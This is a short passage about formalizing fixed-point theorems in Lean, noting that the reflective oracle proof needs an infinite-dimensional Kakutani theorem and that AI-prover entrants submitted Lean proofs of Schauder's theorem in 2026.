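The reflective oracle proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. According to Lean's page on Kakutani's theorem, Mathlib doesn't include even the finite-dimensional version. Schauder's theorem extends Brouwer's to compact convex sets in Banach spaces, which are complete spaces with a notion of length and can have infinitely many dimensions. Between 26 May and 1 June 2026, four entrants using AI provers submitted Lean proofs of Schauder's theorem that Lean's page lists as solutions. Each also proves Brouwer's theorem, which is a special case. Schauder's theorem applies to continuous maps of the infinite cube,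 but not to the set-valued map that gives a reflective oracle.
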